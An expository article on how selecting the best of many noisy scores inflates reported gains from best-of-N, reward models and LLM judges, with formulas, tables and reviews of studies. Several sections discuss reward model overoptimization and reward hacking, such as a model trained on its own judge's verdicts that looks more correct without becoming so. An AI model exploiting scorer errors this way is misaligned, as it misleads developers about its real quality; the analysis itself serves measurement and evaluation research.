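# Statistical inflation in reported gains from search-based alignment methods

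## Why the best of many noisy scores overstates the gain

Search-based alignment methods aim to make an AI system behave as its developers or users want by generating a number of candidates, scoring each one, and keeping the one with the highest score. In the best-known version, called best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to the same question, and a reward model (a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer) picks the one the user sees. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe best-of-N as widely used and note the standard worry that an answer can earn a high predicted reward without being any better.

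Besides candidate answers, researchers search over the random noise from which an image generator starts a picture, random changes to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and the wording of prompts. Some search over scaffolds, the programs around a model that give it tools and divide up its work. Companies have also searched over whole models by testing several private variants on a leaderboard and publishing the best. The scorer can be a reward model, a language model acting as judge, a program that checks images, or a test set with known answers.

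All of these scorers make errors. A candidate can get the highest score because it is good or because errors raised its score, and picking the highest score selects for both. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, and so is any gain a developer calculates from it.

The selection score is the score used to choose among candidates. A candidate's held-out score comes from data or scorer calls that played no part in choosing it. A candidate's inflation is its selection score minus its held-out score. The overstatement of a gain is the gain measured on selection scores minus the gain measured on held-out scores. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this overstatement equals the winner's inflation minus the inflation of the search's starting point. If the starting point is a fixed system that nobody picked for its score, its expected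 inflation is zero, so the overstatement equals the winner's inflation on average.

### The optimizer's curse

The problem is older than machine learning. Harrison and March, in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984), named the gap between a chosen option's actual value and the decision maker's estimate. Smith and Winkler, in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), showed that the chosen option is on average worth less than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. Their setting was decision analysis, where a consultant estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

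Their simplest example has three projects, each worth zero. Each estimate is zero plus a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a client who always picks that project expects 0.85 and gets zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the general result from two inequalities. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, because it is the highest of all. The winner's true value is at most the true value of the truly best option. The winner's error (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

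Economists and statisticians also call the effect the winner's curse. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) treat the two names as interchangeable when they discuss A/B tests, the randomized experiments companies use to compare versions of a product.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

The proof gives the direction of the error, but estimating its size requires a model. Suppose that the candidates' true values are normally distributed around their average with standard deviation s, and that the scorer adds to each an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have standard deviation √(s² + e²).

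The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, a known number of standard deviations above the mean. For N = 4 that number is 1.03, for N = 16 it is 1.77, and for N = 100 it is about 2.5. Call it κ. Then

measured lead of the winner over the average candidate = κ × √(s² + e²).

To find the real part, take any candidate whose score lies x points above average. Some of x is merit and some is luck. The covariance between true value and score is s², since the error has nothing to do with the true value, and the variance of the score is s² + e². The best guess of the candidate's true lead is therefore x multiplied by the ratio of the two. Knowing that the candidate also happened to come first changes nothing, because its rivals' scores carry no information about its own error. So

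real lead = s²/(s² + e²) × measured lead.

The ratio s²/(s² + e²) is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between candidates. Hu and Tang derive the same result for language models that rewrite their own instructions.

If s = 2 percentage points, e = 4 points and N = 16, the scores have a standard deviation of √(4 + 16), or 4.47 points, and the winner's measured lead is 1.77 × 4.47, or about 7.9 points. The reliability is 4/20, or 0.2, so about 1.6 points of the lead are real and the other 6.3 are inflation. An error of 4 points is realistic, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that standard error for a model that solves half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a common programming test.

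| Candidates (N) | Scorer error (e) | Measured lead | Real lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 4 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| 16 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

*All figures in percentage points, with s = 2 throughout.*

Widening the search from 4 candidates to 100 more than doubles the real lead, but it adds only 1.3 real points while adding 5.3 points of inflation. Reducing e from 4 to 1 doubles the real lead but halves the measured lead, so a team that wants to report a large gain has an incentive not to improve its scorer. Halving e also takes four times as many test items, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of items.

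The overstatement depends on how large the real differences are relative to the noise. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove that when several models share one validation set, the expected excess of the top score over the best model's true value is largest when all the models are equally good. Smith and Winkler had found the same pattern with three options. The expected disappointment falls from 0.85 when the options are equally good to 0.54 when their true values lie one noise standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 at two standard deviations apart. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two figures. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the article, traced those values to an error in their simulation, but Ben-Haim's notes from 2019 still reproduce them.

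The formula is reasonably accurate on real candidates. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite on 600 questions that the search never used. They then split those questions, picked the best rewrite of each batch on a small part and scored it on the rest. Over nine settings, with between 8 and 256 questions in the small part, the fraction of the winner's lead that remained on the other questions differed from the formula's prediction by 0.064 on average. The formula predicted too large a fraction where a few rewrites scored very badly, because true values with such heavy tails are not normally distributed. With 16 questions in the small part, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained.

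The formula also depends on normality to make reliability the same for every N, which would let a developer measure it on a small search and apply it to a large one. With real scores, the tails may not be normal, and reliability may then change with N. *The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) shows that auditing only small searches can be insufficient to determine what happens in a larger one.

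### Errors that candidates share

So far we have assumed that each candidate's error is independent, but in practice candidates usually share some of their error. Smith and Winkler give the example of competing plans for developing an oil field, all of which rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but their ranking does not change.

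Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. In the extreme case where the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's estimate has no bias.

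Similarly, an easy set of 16 questions raises the scores of all prompts tested on it. Hu and Tang therefore split the error in a candidate's measured gain into a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to that candidate. Only the specific part belongs in the formula for the lead, and in their experiments it made up roughly 44% to 60% of the error variance. If half the error variance in the worked example were shared, the measured lead would drop from 7.9 to 6.1 points and the real lead would rise from 1.6 to 2.0. The shared part makes a reported gain over the starting system less certain, but it does not bias the gain on a fresh set of questions.

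This makes the inflation harder to calculate from the outside. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) points out that a worst-case ceiling based on total variance is too loose when candidates share error, because shared error adds to the total variance but cancels in the score differences that decide the winner. Relying on the number of candidates can mislead even more. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimates that pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Since κ is 0.85 for three independent draws and 2.5 for a hundred, putting the raw number of prompts into the formula could give an inflation estimate about three times too high.

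### A noisy choice still gains something

The search still produces a real lead whenever the candidates truly differ and the scores carry any information about the difference. In the worked example, a perfect scorer would have found a candidate 3.5 points above average. The noisy scorer found one 1.6 points above average, or 45% of the available gain, although only 20% of its measured lead was real. In general, the share of the available gain that a search captures equals the correlation between scores and true values, which is the square root of the reliability.

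That rule can be compared with data from Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, in which a language model judge chose among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the judge's scores correlated 0.27 with the reference scores. The judge's choices captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. The rule gives 27%. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and answers almost always tied for the top score.

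Pooling data across prompts can make a judge seem more reliable at choosing between answers than it is. In Landesberg's data, the pooled correlation between the judge and the reference was 0.47, well above the correlation within prompts. Most of the pooled correlation came from the judge and the reference agreeing that some prompts draw better answers than others, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. For that choice, the relevant measure is reliability among the candidate answers to a single prompt.

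Berman and colleagues formally separate the question of how far the winner's estimate lies above its true value from the question of regret, which is how much the decision maker loses by not picking the truly best option. Regret depends only on which option is chosen, so taking the top scorer can be the right decision even when its score is badly inflated. In that case the estimate needs correcting, for instance by shrinkage, which pulls an extreme estimate toward the average in proportion to how noisy it is.

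The formula gives a lead over the *average candidate*, but a developer usually cares about the gain over the system already in use. A candidate can be better than the average candidate and still be worse than the current system. In Hu and Tang's experiments, once the first rewrite had improved a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the instruction they would have replaced. Suppose the average candidate in the worked example is 3 points worse than the current system. The winner then has a measured gain of 4.9 points, but adopting it makes the system 1.4 points worse.

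### Noise, bias and what rescoring removes

The error e in the formula is selection noise, meaning random error that would differ on a fresh draw of test items, random seeds or scorer calls. Scorers also make errors that stay the same from one draw to the next, such as when a judge gives extra credit for length. These errors are scorer bias, and a search exploits them just as readily.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how large the overstatement can get. Zhou trained a small language model on grade-school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on whether its answers were right as the reward. The judge saw no reference answers, and Zhou restricted the model's reasoning so that its accuracy stayed low. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but a hidden check against the known solutions put the true accuracy at about 20% both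 before and after training. Zhou found the same pattern in programming and competition mathematics with best-of-N selection and no training. Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks, so any pressure toward high scores favours wrong answers that look right.

Bias can also inflate the winner's lead, and rerunning the scorer, the obvious test for noise, does not detect it. Suppose the scorer in the worked example also has a repeatable error, unrelated to true quality, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner's measured lead is now about 8.7 points. Running the same scorer again reduces the lead to about 2.9, which a developer might take as the true figure. The real lead is 1.4. The rest of the 2.9 points is bias, which further runs would not remove because it repeats in every run. When the search is wide and the bias large, a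 higher score can even go with a worse answer, a problem researchers call reward model overoptimization.

Different forms of held-out rescoring therefore remove different errors. The simplest keeps the candidate, the test items and the scorer, and makes fresh scorer calls to address randomness in the scorer. For this reason, evaluators using *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, run the judge several times on each result and report the spread. If the candidate is a prompt or a model, a fresh run also draws new answers from it. Wang measured the noise from sampling answers across many tests and found that it usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions when two models are compared on the same questions.

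Running the models again on the same questions does not remove the luck in which questions were chosen. Wang's example is a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because the number correct has a standard deviation of about 5. Only new test questions remove that luck. This works for a prompt, a scaffold or a set of weights, which can be tested on new questions unchanged. Best-of-N answers are different because the method generates new answers and selects among them for every question, and each selection inflates the score again.

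Testing on fresh items does not remove the scorer's bias. To address that, the developer needs an independent scorer, whose errors are not correlated with those of the scorer that made the choice. *MERCI Cards* recommends taking the judge from a different model family than the system under test, since models tend to favour output from their own family. Zhou's results suggest that this is often too weak. A judge from another family accepted 92% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 76% before training, and a panel of judges from three families still accepted 55%, even though all of them had to agree. Comparison with the known solutions exposed the errors. So did making the judge commit to its own answer before it assessed the candidate's, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. A scorer's independence seems to depend more on what it bases its verdict on than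 on who built it.

Any form of rescoring works only if nobody uses the new scores to choose. If a team rescores its ten best prompts on fresh questions and then ships the top one, it has run a second, smaller search, and the new scores are selection scores too.

### Search costs paid once and on every query

Even if a gain survives all of this rescoring, the search method may not be the cause, because a simpler method might have done as well with the same computing power. A compute-matched baseline tests this by giving a simpler method the same number of generations and scorer calls, and the same feedback.

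The compute that a comparison has to match depends on whether a method uses it once, during a search, or on every query. Suppose a team tries 100 prompts on 200 questions each, which takes 20,000 answers, and then uses the winning prompt for a million queries. The search adds 2% to the number of answers generated, and each query still needs only one answer. The same holds for a search over weights. Best-of-16, by contrast, needs 16 answers and 16 scores for every query.

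Best-of-16 should be compared with another method that uses 16 answers per query, such as choosing the most common final answer. Comparing it with a single answer mixes the benefit of the scorer with the benefit of fifteen extra attempts. The baseline for the prompt search should get the same 20,000 scored answers during development, perhaps used to test randomly written prompts, and then one answer per query in use. If a long search produces a scaffold that calls the model ten times per task, its baseline needs both the same development budget and ten calls per task.

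## Best-of-N sampling with a learned reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs one number instead of text. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer in each pair is better. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

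1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A lead of one point then means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

A trained reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so all of its error is scorer bias. A language model judge's scores, by contrast, can vary between calls. If a developer rescores the winner of a best-of-N search with the same reward model, the calculated inflation is zero, however bad the answer is. Fresh prompts don't reveal the inflation either, so detecting it requires a different scorer.

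### Gold and proxy reward models

People could score the chosen answers independently of the reward model, but tracking a small effect across many values of N takes a very large number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained on human feedback. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters then generated the answers, a proxy selected one, and the gold model scored it.

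This set-up treats the gold model's score as the truth, so it serves as a held-out score. To put the two scores on a common scale, Gao and colleagues set the base model's average to zero on both and recalibrated the proxies against the gold model's preferences. As N grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell.

They described the curve in terms of how far best-of-N moves the answers away from those the base model normally gives. Suppose we rank all the answers the base model might write by proxy score, and let u be the share of them that a given answer beats. An ordinary answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N lands at u with density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1 as N grows. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is then

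KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

That is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

gold score = d × (α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. They settled on this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at the base model's level at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaks at N = 16, for example, it should be back where it started at N ≈ 4,200.

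The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d. If its slope is a, the overstatement is about (a − α)d + βd². Gao and colleagues interpret the first term as the effect of random-looking error, and derive for it the same ratio of variances that we called reliability. Normally distributed error that is unrelated to quality makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but can't make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers past the point where length helps.

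Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, selection produced a smaller gain, but the proxies overstated gold scores by almost the same amount.

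Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. They increased the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain that each proxy reached at any N. With the smallest proxy, this peak followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992). Log M fit almost as well (0.990), while √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fit much worse. Under the better fits, the peak rises slowly with more data. The 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40%.

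Their theory explains why both data and search matter. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, the expected gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL divergence passes roughly log(pM), a wider search has nothing left to gain and may do harm. The right N therefore depends on how much preference data went into the reward model, which a paper that reports only N and the score leaves out.

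### Errors that scorers share

The gold model is also a reward model and makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues list the answers that won at different values of N for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model, so the gold score exposed the proxy's error. At N = 30,000 the winner was an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge's gold score. Most people who know the riddle would rate the sponge higher. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to human judges.

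A second reward model can help detect inflation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that optimizing for one reward model can fail to improve the score from another trained on the same data. If the score used for selection rises while the second model's score stays flat, that is good evidence of inflation. A rise in both scores is weaker evidence of a real gain, because the two models may have learned the same mistake.

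The same limit applies to ensembles, which use several reward models to choose an answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) tested three ways of combining the models' scores, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt: taking the lowest score, subtracting a penalty for disagreement, and averaging. Under best-of-N, the first two methods showed no decline in the gold score, but averaging did when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

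Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues. Their ensembles did better than single reward models, and did best when the members came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in the final training stage. But some reward hacking remained, because every member made similar errors. The difference between the two studies may come partly from the gold-model set-up. When a gold model supplies the labels, any systematic flaw in those labels counts as truth, so the experiment can only reveal errors that the proxies made in learning from them. Those errors vary between training runs, so an ensemble can detect them when its members disagree. If human labellers consistently favour confident-sounding answers, however, every member will learn the same preference, and the ensemble won't detect it. Zhou's panel of judges from three model families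 had much the same problem.

### How a rare error comes to dominate

Under the previous section's normal model, inflation grows only slowly with N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers errors with any distribution. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from the base model. Best-of-N draws N answers, so its probability of returning any particular answer is at most N times the base model's. The selected answer's average squared error is therefore at most N × ε², and its average inflation is at most √N × ε. For N = 100, this bound is 10ε, compared with at most about 2.5ε for independent normal errors.

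A reward model with a low average error can still select bad answers often in best-of-N sampling if its rare errors are large. Suppose a model scores answers from 0 to 1 and is nearly perfect, except that one answer in every 400 is worthless but scores 1. The model's root-mean-square error is only 0.05, and an audit of 100 random answers would miss the problem 78% of the time. But if good answers score slightly below 1, best-of-N selects a worthless answer whenever the sample contains one. This happens on about 4% of prompts with best-of-16, 22% with best-of-100 and 63% with best-of-400.

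Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-N falls short of a better method of answering. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as C/N, because a small sample may not contain a good answer. Here C measures how much more often the better method gives its good answers than the base model does. The second is √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's error, and it grows because choosing from more samples tends to select answers that the reward model overrates. Even with the best N, the bound scales as ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N does that badly. Other methods can reduce the shortfall to the order of ε. Ignoring constants, a reward model error of 0.01 would then produce a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.05. Best-of-N can match this only if no good answer is extremely rare under the base model.

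Inference-time pessimism, the proposed alternative, separates the number of samples, N, from the strength of selection. Each answer's weight is the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, divided by a constant β (not the β in Gao's curve). Answers below the threshold get zero weight, and the threshold is set so that the average weight is one. The method then picks an answer at random in proportion to these weights. No answer can become more than about R/β times as likely as under the base model, where R is the maximum reward. This cap replaces N in the argument above, so a larger N no longer raises the limit on inflation. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy under inference-time pessimism levelled off.

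The ideal β depends on ε and C, and a fair comparison should account for the fact that a developer usually knows neither. The method also draws one batch of N answers to set the threshold and up to about N more to pick from, so a compute-matched best-of-N baseline should get up to 2N answers. Other remedies make different assumptions about where the errors lie. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) builds a pessimistic form of best-of-N by assuming that the reward model errs only on features outside its training data. Best-of-Tails, which *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes in a review of such methods, estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and adjusts how cautiously it selects accordingly.

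### Choosing N or the selection temperature

A simpler remedy is to keep best-of-N and choose the N that maximizes the average true reward. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, start from the density N·u^(N−1) that we used for the KL divergence. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile u, then the average true reward of best-of-N is the integral of r(u) × N·u^(N−1) from 0 to 1. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the N at which the derivative of this integral with respect to N is zero.

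Soft best-of-N chooses each answer with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), where λ can be tuned. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Lowering λ lets a developer keep a large pool of answers without always taking the top-scoring one. In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy reward wrong only for the 5% of answers it scored highest. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also tested small Pythia models, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. Tuning found the peak in gold reward where there was one. Where the proxy was misleading at all scores, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

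Khalaf and colleagues state that as N grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact example of the last case. When the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, selection makes the results worse immediately, even at small N.

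However, the single turning point isn't guaranteed for every true reward, as their theorem claims. If r(u) = 1 + u − 2u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, the average true reward of best-of-N peaks at N = 2, reaches a low near N = 150 and then rises again. An algorithm that looks for one zero of the derivative could stop at the wrong one. It is safer to calculate the whole curve, which takes only one pool of answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) does this with 256 answers per prompt. After sorting them by proxy score, the answer with rank i (counting from the bottom) wins a random draw of n answers with probability

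C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(256, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for every n up to 256. The same weights applied to the proxy score minus the gold score give the expected inflation.

All of this requires true scores, or scores from a much better judge, for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, for calibration, from a scorer that is too expensive to run on every query. Because the developer uses those scores to choose N or λ, they need new scores to report the gain.

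### Gains reported for guided decoding

Guided decoding uses a reward model to steer an answer while the language model produces it, or to choose the prompt. Papers on these methods often report the average reward of the final answers. If the same reward model did the steering, that average is a selection score and can rank methods in the wrong order. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models, each choosing among up to 405 answers from small Gemma models. The standard Bradley–Terry model gave its own choices the highest normalized scores of the three, but a separate gold model scored those choices lowest.

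Two papers show how much reporting details matter. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2025) presents SEA, which starts from the base model's answer and repeatedly adjusts its token scores in the direction that raises the reward. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (Nakamura, Mahmud et al., 2025) presents HIA, which writes 128 versions of a prompt, predicts which will lead to good answers, and sends only the top K to the model that answers.

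| | SEA (Yuan and colleagues) | HIA (Nakamura and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer guiding the search | A 3-billion-parameter reward model | Small models that predict the reward without seeing an answer |
| Scorer reporting the result | The same model for average reward; separate classifiers, judges and answer keys for task results | The reference reward models that the small models approximate |
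| Same generations as best-of-N? | No, but similar running time in one test | Yes |
| Same scorer calls as best-of-N? | No | No, 128 extra predictions per objective |

Yuan and colleagues report that SEA increased the average reward on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 75%, from 6.19 to 10.83. That percentage is meaningless because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would reduce the increase to 29% without changing any answers. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 32%, which is nine more correct answers out of 200. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence for a real gain is weak.

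Their best-of-N results also show that reward can rise without an improvement in accuracy. With the same reward model, going from 8 to 64 answers raised the average reward by 3.0 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and by 2.6 points on MATH. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57% on GSM8K but fell from 19.5% to 16% on MATH.

The single-answer baseline is harder to interpret. On MATH, its average reward was 6.19, while best-of-8 averaged 4.84. Choosing the highest of eight scores can't lower the average if the answers come from the same distribution, and a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The single answers probably came from different sampling settings, so part of the difference in accuracy between one answer and best-of-N may be unrelated to the reward model.

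SEA's strongest results are on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, where a separate classifier judged the answers. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers was 66% with no search, 44% with best-of-64 and 5.6% with SEA. Running time doesn't seem to explain the advantage. With an 8-billion-parameter model, best-of-128 took 11.3 seconds per request and left 7.1% of answers harmful, while SEA took 9.2 seconds and left 3.9%. But SEA made up to 200 gradient evaluations in that time (four starting points with 50 steps each), so the two methods differed in both the number of generations and the number of scorer calls.

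The reward model may also account for less of the gain than it seems to. When Yuan and colleagues removed it from SEA, the 1-billion-parameter model's share of harmful responses still fell to 19.6%, a drop of 46 percentage points compared with 60 for the full method. They attribute this to SEA's random exploration. It could also come from SEA's last step, in which the language model is told to revise its own output. Their description of best-of-N includes no such step. Best-of-64 followed by the same revision would be a useful baseline.

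HIA raises a different problem because the models that score its results are closely related to the ones that guide it. In these experiments, a user requests particular levels of traits such as verbosity or complexity, and the method succeeds if the reference reward models assign the answer exactly those levels. The small predictors that guide HIA have the same architecture as the reference models and were trained on similar data. With K = 1, the reference models are not used to choose the answer, and they score the actual answer, so their scores can reveal a bad prediction. With larger K, they are used both to choose among the answers and to measure the result, so the reported result is a selection score. Human ratings of the final answers would check both cases.

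Nakamura and colleagues gave their baselines the same number of prompt rewrites and answers. But at K = 1, the baseline called best-of-N picks one of the 128 rewritten prompts at random. Compared with this random choice, HIA raised the success rate from 24% to 31% for goals with one trait. When the goal was a level of one political ideology, adding the predictors to beam search, which refines the prompt over several rounds, lowered the success rate from 25% to 21%. As K approached 16, choosing prompts at random began to do better than choosing them with the predictors.

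The budget of "one query" also leaves out most of the computing. Nakamura and colleagues assume that rewriting prompts takes little computing compared with answering them. That may be true for someone who pays for a commercial model and rewrites prompts with a small local one, but in the main experiments the same 70-billion-parameter model did both. With limits of 256 tokens per prompt and 512 per answer, 128 rewrites can use as many output tokens as 64 full answers. The baseline that leaves the prompt unchanged got one answer, while a compute-matched version would get up to about 65. The reference reward models would choose among these answers, and a separate scorer would evaluate the one chosen.

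## Best-of-N sampling with a judge whose scores vary

Instead of training a reward model, many developers ask a general-purpose language model to grade each answer, say from 1 to 10. This judge can give the same answer a 7 on one call and a 9 on the next. Best-of-N then favours answers that scored high by chance, and the highest score rises with N even if all the answers are equally good. Unlike a reward model's errors, which repeat, this part of a judge's error changes from call to call, so a developer can measure it by calling the judge again on the same answer.

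### Why the same answer gets different scores

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a number) and then draws one at random, so a model used as a judge can give the same answer different scores on different calls. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning also varies and can lead to a different score. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 7 with probability 30%, an 8 with 50% and a 9 with 20%, for an average of 7.9. If N answers all have these probabilities, the chance that at least one gets a 9 is 1 − 0.8^N. The highest score averages 8.6 for N = 4 and 9.0 for N = 16, and the whole rise above 7.9 is inflation.

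Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this variation by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score two answers to each of 29 questions, with each answer scored 50 times. The scores of a given answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points on a ten-point scale, close to the 0.7 in the example above. The two answers to each question differed by only about 0.28 points in average score. Under the normal model, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points between answers and a reliability of about 0.14. This is well below the 0.55 that the noise's 44.7% share of the total variance would suggest, because the total includes differences between questions, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same question. Yagubyan deliberately picked answers of similar quality, so reliability should be higher when answers vary more.

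Developers can reduce the noise by lowering the judge's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that in a test on 30 answers, the standard deviation of repeated scores fell from 1.01 at temperature 1 to 0.07 at temperature 0.

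Some variation can remain even at temperature 0. Servers process requests in batches, and an analysis quoted by Willison (2025) attributes the variation to batch sizes that change with server load. When Yagubyan's judges chose the better of two answers, 13.6% of their verdicts at temperature 1 went against their own majority verdict. At temperature 0, the figure was 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

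Other models' judgements vary too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks. The most consistent judge gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Making the scores repeatable doesn't make them accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation in repeated scores to the temperature setting, depending on the judge. But changing the temperature hardly affected how harsh or lenient each judge was on average. Averaging many calls doesn't remove that bias, and a deterministic judge, like a reward model, makes the same error each time it scores the same response.

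### Choosing on some scores and evaluating on the others

*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) starts from a table with K scores for each candidate. The naive estimate of the value of best-of-N, the highest average score among the candidates, tends to be too high because it is a selection score. Shah and Li instead choose the winner on J columns of the table and evaluate it on the remaining K − J, then rotate the columns and average the results.

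Suppose K = 3 and J = 2, and the judge has scored three equally good answers, each of which would average 7 over many calls:

| Answer | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7.67 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.00 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.33 |

1. On columns 1 and 2, A wins with an average of 8. Its score in column 3 is 7.
2. On columns 2 and 3, B wins with an average of 7.5. Its score in column 1 is 6.
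3. On columns 3 and 1, A wins with an average of 8. Its score in column 2 is 7.

The estimate is the average of 7, 6 and 7, or 6.67, while the naive estimate is 7.67. The true value is 7. Over many such tables, the naive estimate is too high on average, but the errors of the first estimate average zero because the score used to evaluate a winner is never used to choose it.

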